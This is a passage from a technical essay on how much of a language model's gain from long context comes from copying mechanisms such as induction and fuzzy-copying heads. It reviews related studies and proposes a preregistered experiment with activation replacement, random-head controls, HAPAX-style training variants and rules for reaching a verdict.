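| Fuzzy copier, Llama 2 tokens | 42.7 | 28.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.2 | 57.1 | 64.4 |

On FineWeb web pages, the fuzzy copier predicted the next token correctly about 65 per cent as often as GPT-2 and half as often as Llama-2-7B. These ratios don't measure how much of the gain from context comes from copying, because a language model could predict many of the copier's correct tokens from the last few words alone.

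The fuzzy copier also depends heavily on its matcher, a small transformer that Kim and colleagues trained to treat two passages as similar when a large language model would predict similar next tokens after them. Much of the prediction therefore takes place during matching, and a copier with a good enough matcher of this kind might reproduce almost any prediction.

Nor do these results give a loss curve. Kim and colleagues did not compute perplexity, because such predictors often give the correct token a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. The soft-matching formula of D'Angelo and colleagues avoids this, since the start marker gives every token a small probability. One could then mix the copier with the language model's own prediction from a short context:

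p(v) = (1 − λ) p_short(v) + λ p_copy(v)

Suppose the model's loss at token 500 is 3.00 nats with only the last 49 tokens as context and 2.60 with the full context, and the mixture's loss is 2.76. The copier then reproduces 0.24 of the 0.40 nats gained from the full context, or 60 per cent. Setting the matching strength β to zero reduces the copier to a count of the words used so far, so a second run with this setting would show how much of the 60 per cent depends on matching.

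In artificial text, one can know in advance how much copying can improve prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained matched transformers on ordered and shuffled sequences of 64 symbols. Each sequence had its own table of which symbol tends to follow which, so order was useful only for learning what had followed the current symbol before. With moderately predictable tables, order improved prediction by 0.263 bits (0.18 nats) after 64 symbols, compared with 0.262 bits for the best possible predictor. Order did not help when the next symbol did not depend on the current one. Natural text has no such reference value.

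A copying component can also take the place of long-range attention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* includes models whose attention layers reach back only 256 tokens. On 100 documents of 2,048 tokens, such a model had a perplexity of 9.65, against 9.17 for one with full attention. Adding a separate component that could copy from anywhere in the document brought the short-range model to 9.24, closing 85 per cent of the gap in nats. But the component also improves training in general, and the full-attention model reached 9.06 with it. The gap between the two models with the component is 61 per cent smaller than the original gap.

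This is fairly good evidence that copying can provide most of the benefit of distant attention. But it covers only a small part of the gain from context, since the whole gap is about 0.05 nats and the short-range model already has 256 tokens of context. The component may also select a token for any reason it has learned, not just because the preceding token matches the current one.

A copier that fails to help a model is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. The same study added a copier to finished models without retraining them. This copier compared the model's final vector with those at earlier positions and proposed the tokens that had followed them. Tuning gave it a weight of at most 0.002, which almost switched it off, and the short-range model only went from 9.65 to 9.63. A copier trained together with such a model brought it to 9.24, so the failure must lie in this particular copier.

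Even a successful copier would show only that copying could produce the gain, because very different predictors can agree with the same model. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Nguyen found that rules built from n-gram counts in the training data can match a language model's top choice for up to 68 to 79 per cent of tokens.

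The agreement is more informative where training statistics help little. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens whose contexts were rare in training but which a small and a large model both predict well and almost identically. Completing a pair of tokens from earlier in the text explains 61 per cent of these predictions, compared with 11.2 per cent elsewhere. An induction head alone could make these pair-completing predictions, but the study did not check whether one does.

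### A proposal for a full test

The following proposed design combines published methods that nobody seems to have run together on the same models.

Before measuring anything, the laboratory would publish the claim it is testing, along with its texts, cutoffs and rules for deciding whether the claim holds. A reasonable version of the claim is that in models with more than a billion parameters, heads that copy exactly or by similarity account for more than half of the token-loss difference on web text. The laboratory would train models of four sizes, say 0.4, 1.5, 7 and 30 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. The largest would exceed the 13 billion parameters of the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied.

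The laboratory deletes a random stretch from the start of each of 20,000 held-out documents and takes tokens 490 to 510 as targets, the same positions as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. The model predicts each target from the last 49 tokens and again from all the preceding text. The gain is the average drop in loss from the first prediction to the second. If the gains on individual targets have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.014 nats, even if the 21 targets in a document are no more informative than one.

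The laboratory classifies each target as copyable, nearly copyable, or neither, and scores the three classes separately. It defines "nearly copyable" by a fixed standard of similarity, such as the one Şahin and colleagues used. Targets whose match lies within the last 49 tokens get a separate label.

The heads and MLP layers are divided into six groups. Exact-copying heads are those that pass both the attention test and the copying test on repeated random tokens. Fuzzy-copying heads are those that score high on Feucht and colleagues' causal test for copying whole words. FV heads are those that rank high on the usual causal score. Heads that rank high on more than one of these lists form a fourth group. The remaining heads and the MLP layers are the last two groups.

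**Replacement.** The laboratory runs the model on only the last 49 tokens of the text and records every component's output at each position. It then runs the model on the full text, replacing the outputs of one or more groups at those positions with the recorded ones. This removes only the information those groups would have drawn from earlier text, and keeps what they contribute from general knowledge and nearby text. Replacing the outputs of all six groups gives exactly the short-context prediction, so the gain is zero.

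Testing all 64 combinations of the six groups means processing about 640 million tokens per model, far fewer than it takes to train one. The results cover every order of removal, so they show how much the model depends on the copying heads, how much those heads can contribute alone, and the range of shares in between. The earlier part of the text stays intact, so the previous-token heads still function there. The measured share therefore reflects the heads that bring distant information into the last 49 tokens, rather than the heads that prepared it.

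MLP layers may have to process the information the heads bring in, so part of the credit for copying will go to the MLP layers. The laboratory should also compute the shares with the MLP layers always running normally, so that the credit is divided only among heads.

**Controls.** For each group of heads, the laboratory picks the same number of random heads from the same layers and replaces their outputs with others of similar size, repeating this for at least 20 random draws. Given what Miller and colleagues found, it should also repeat the main comparison with mean ablation and with outputs from unrelated texts.

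Another check applies the logic of causal scrubbing to the text itself. For a copyable target such as "leys", the first version of the document keeps the earlier "urs leys" and replaces everything else before the last 49 tokens with text from another document. The second version keeps everything except the matching pairs. If the model copies, most of the gain should remain in the first version and disappear in the second. If it infers the topic, the opposite should happen.

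**Training.** At the two smaller sizes, the laboratory trains new models with HAPAX and with its stricter version, which also drops near-copies from the loss. Each condition needs three runs and a control that masks the same number of random positions until the end of training. Since HAPAX also trains a model to avoid repetition, a third variant should drop from the loss every position whose preceding token has occurred before, regardless of what followed it then. This removes both the reward and the penalty for copying. It also masks many more tokens, so its control matters even more.

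### Rules for a verdict

Copying passes the threshold if its share is above one half in every order of removal, allowing for statistical error, at all three model sizes above a billion parameters. The example with shares of 66 and 74 per cent would pass, but shares of 26 and 87 per cent would fail because one is below half, even though their average is above it. The verdict should also be the same whether or not heads that rank high on several lists count as copying heads.

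Passing the threshold is consistent with either one copying mechanism or a family of them. To tell which, we have to look at what happens at nearly copyable positions.

| Verdict | Share of the gain | Replacing exact-copying and fuzzy-copying heads | Training without exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Copying heads supply more than half | Replacing the exact-copying heads removes most of the gain at copyable and nearly copyable positions alike | The gain falls at both kinds of position |
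| A family of copying mechanisms | Both groups together supply more than half | Each group matters mainly at its own kind of position, and replacing both removes most of the gain | The gain at nearly copyable positions survives, but not under the stricter version |
| Several distinct mechanisms | Copying heads supply less than half in every order, and FV heads or other heads supply a good deal | Much of the gain survives when both groups are replaced | Much of the gain survives under both versions |
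| Undecided | The range includes one half | The result changes with the replacement, or random heads do almost as much damage | Models with random masking change as much |

The question can be answered even if the replacement and training results disagree. Suppose copying heads supply 70 per cent of the gain from context in ordinary models, but models trained without any reward for copying still gain 0.35 nats. The claim still stands, because it is about what ordinary models use. If instead copying heads supply little of the gain in finished models, but the gain never appears without copying in training, copying probably helps another mechanism develop, which then produces the gain.

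A steady decline in the share as models grow would also limit how widely the verdict applies. If the share fell from 80 per cent in the smallest model to 70, 62 and 55 per cent in the larger ones, the claim would pass at every size tested. But it would probably fail in a model ten times larger, so the laboratory should not extend the claim to models of that size.
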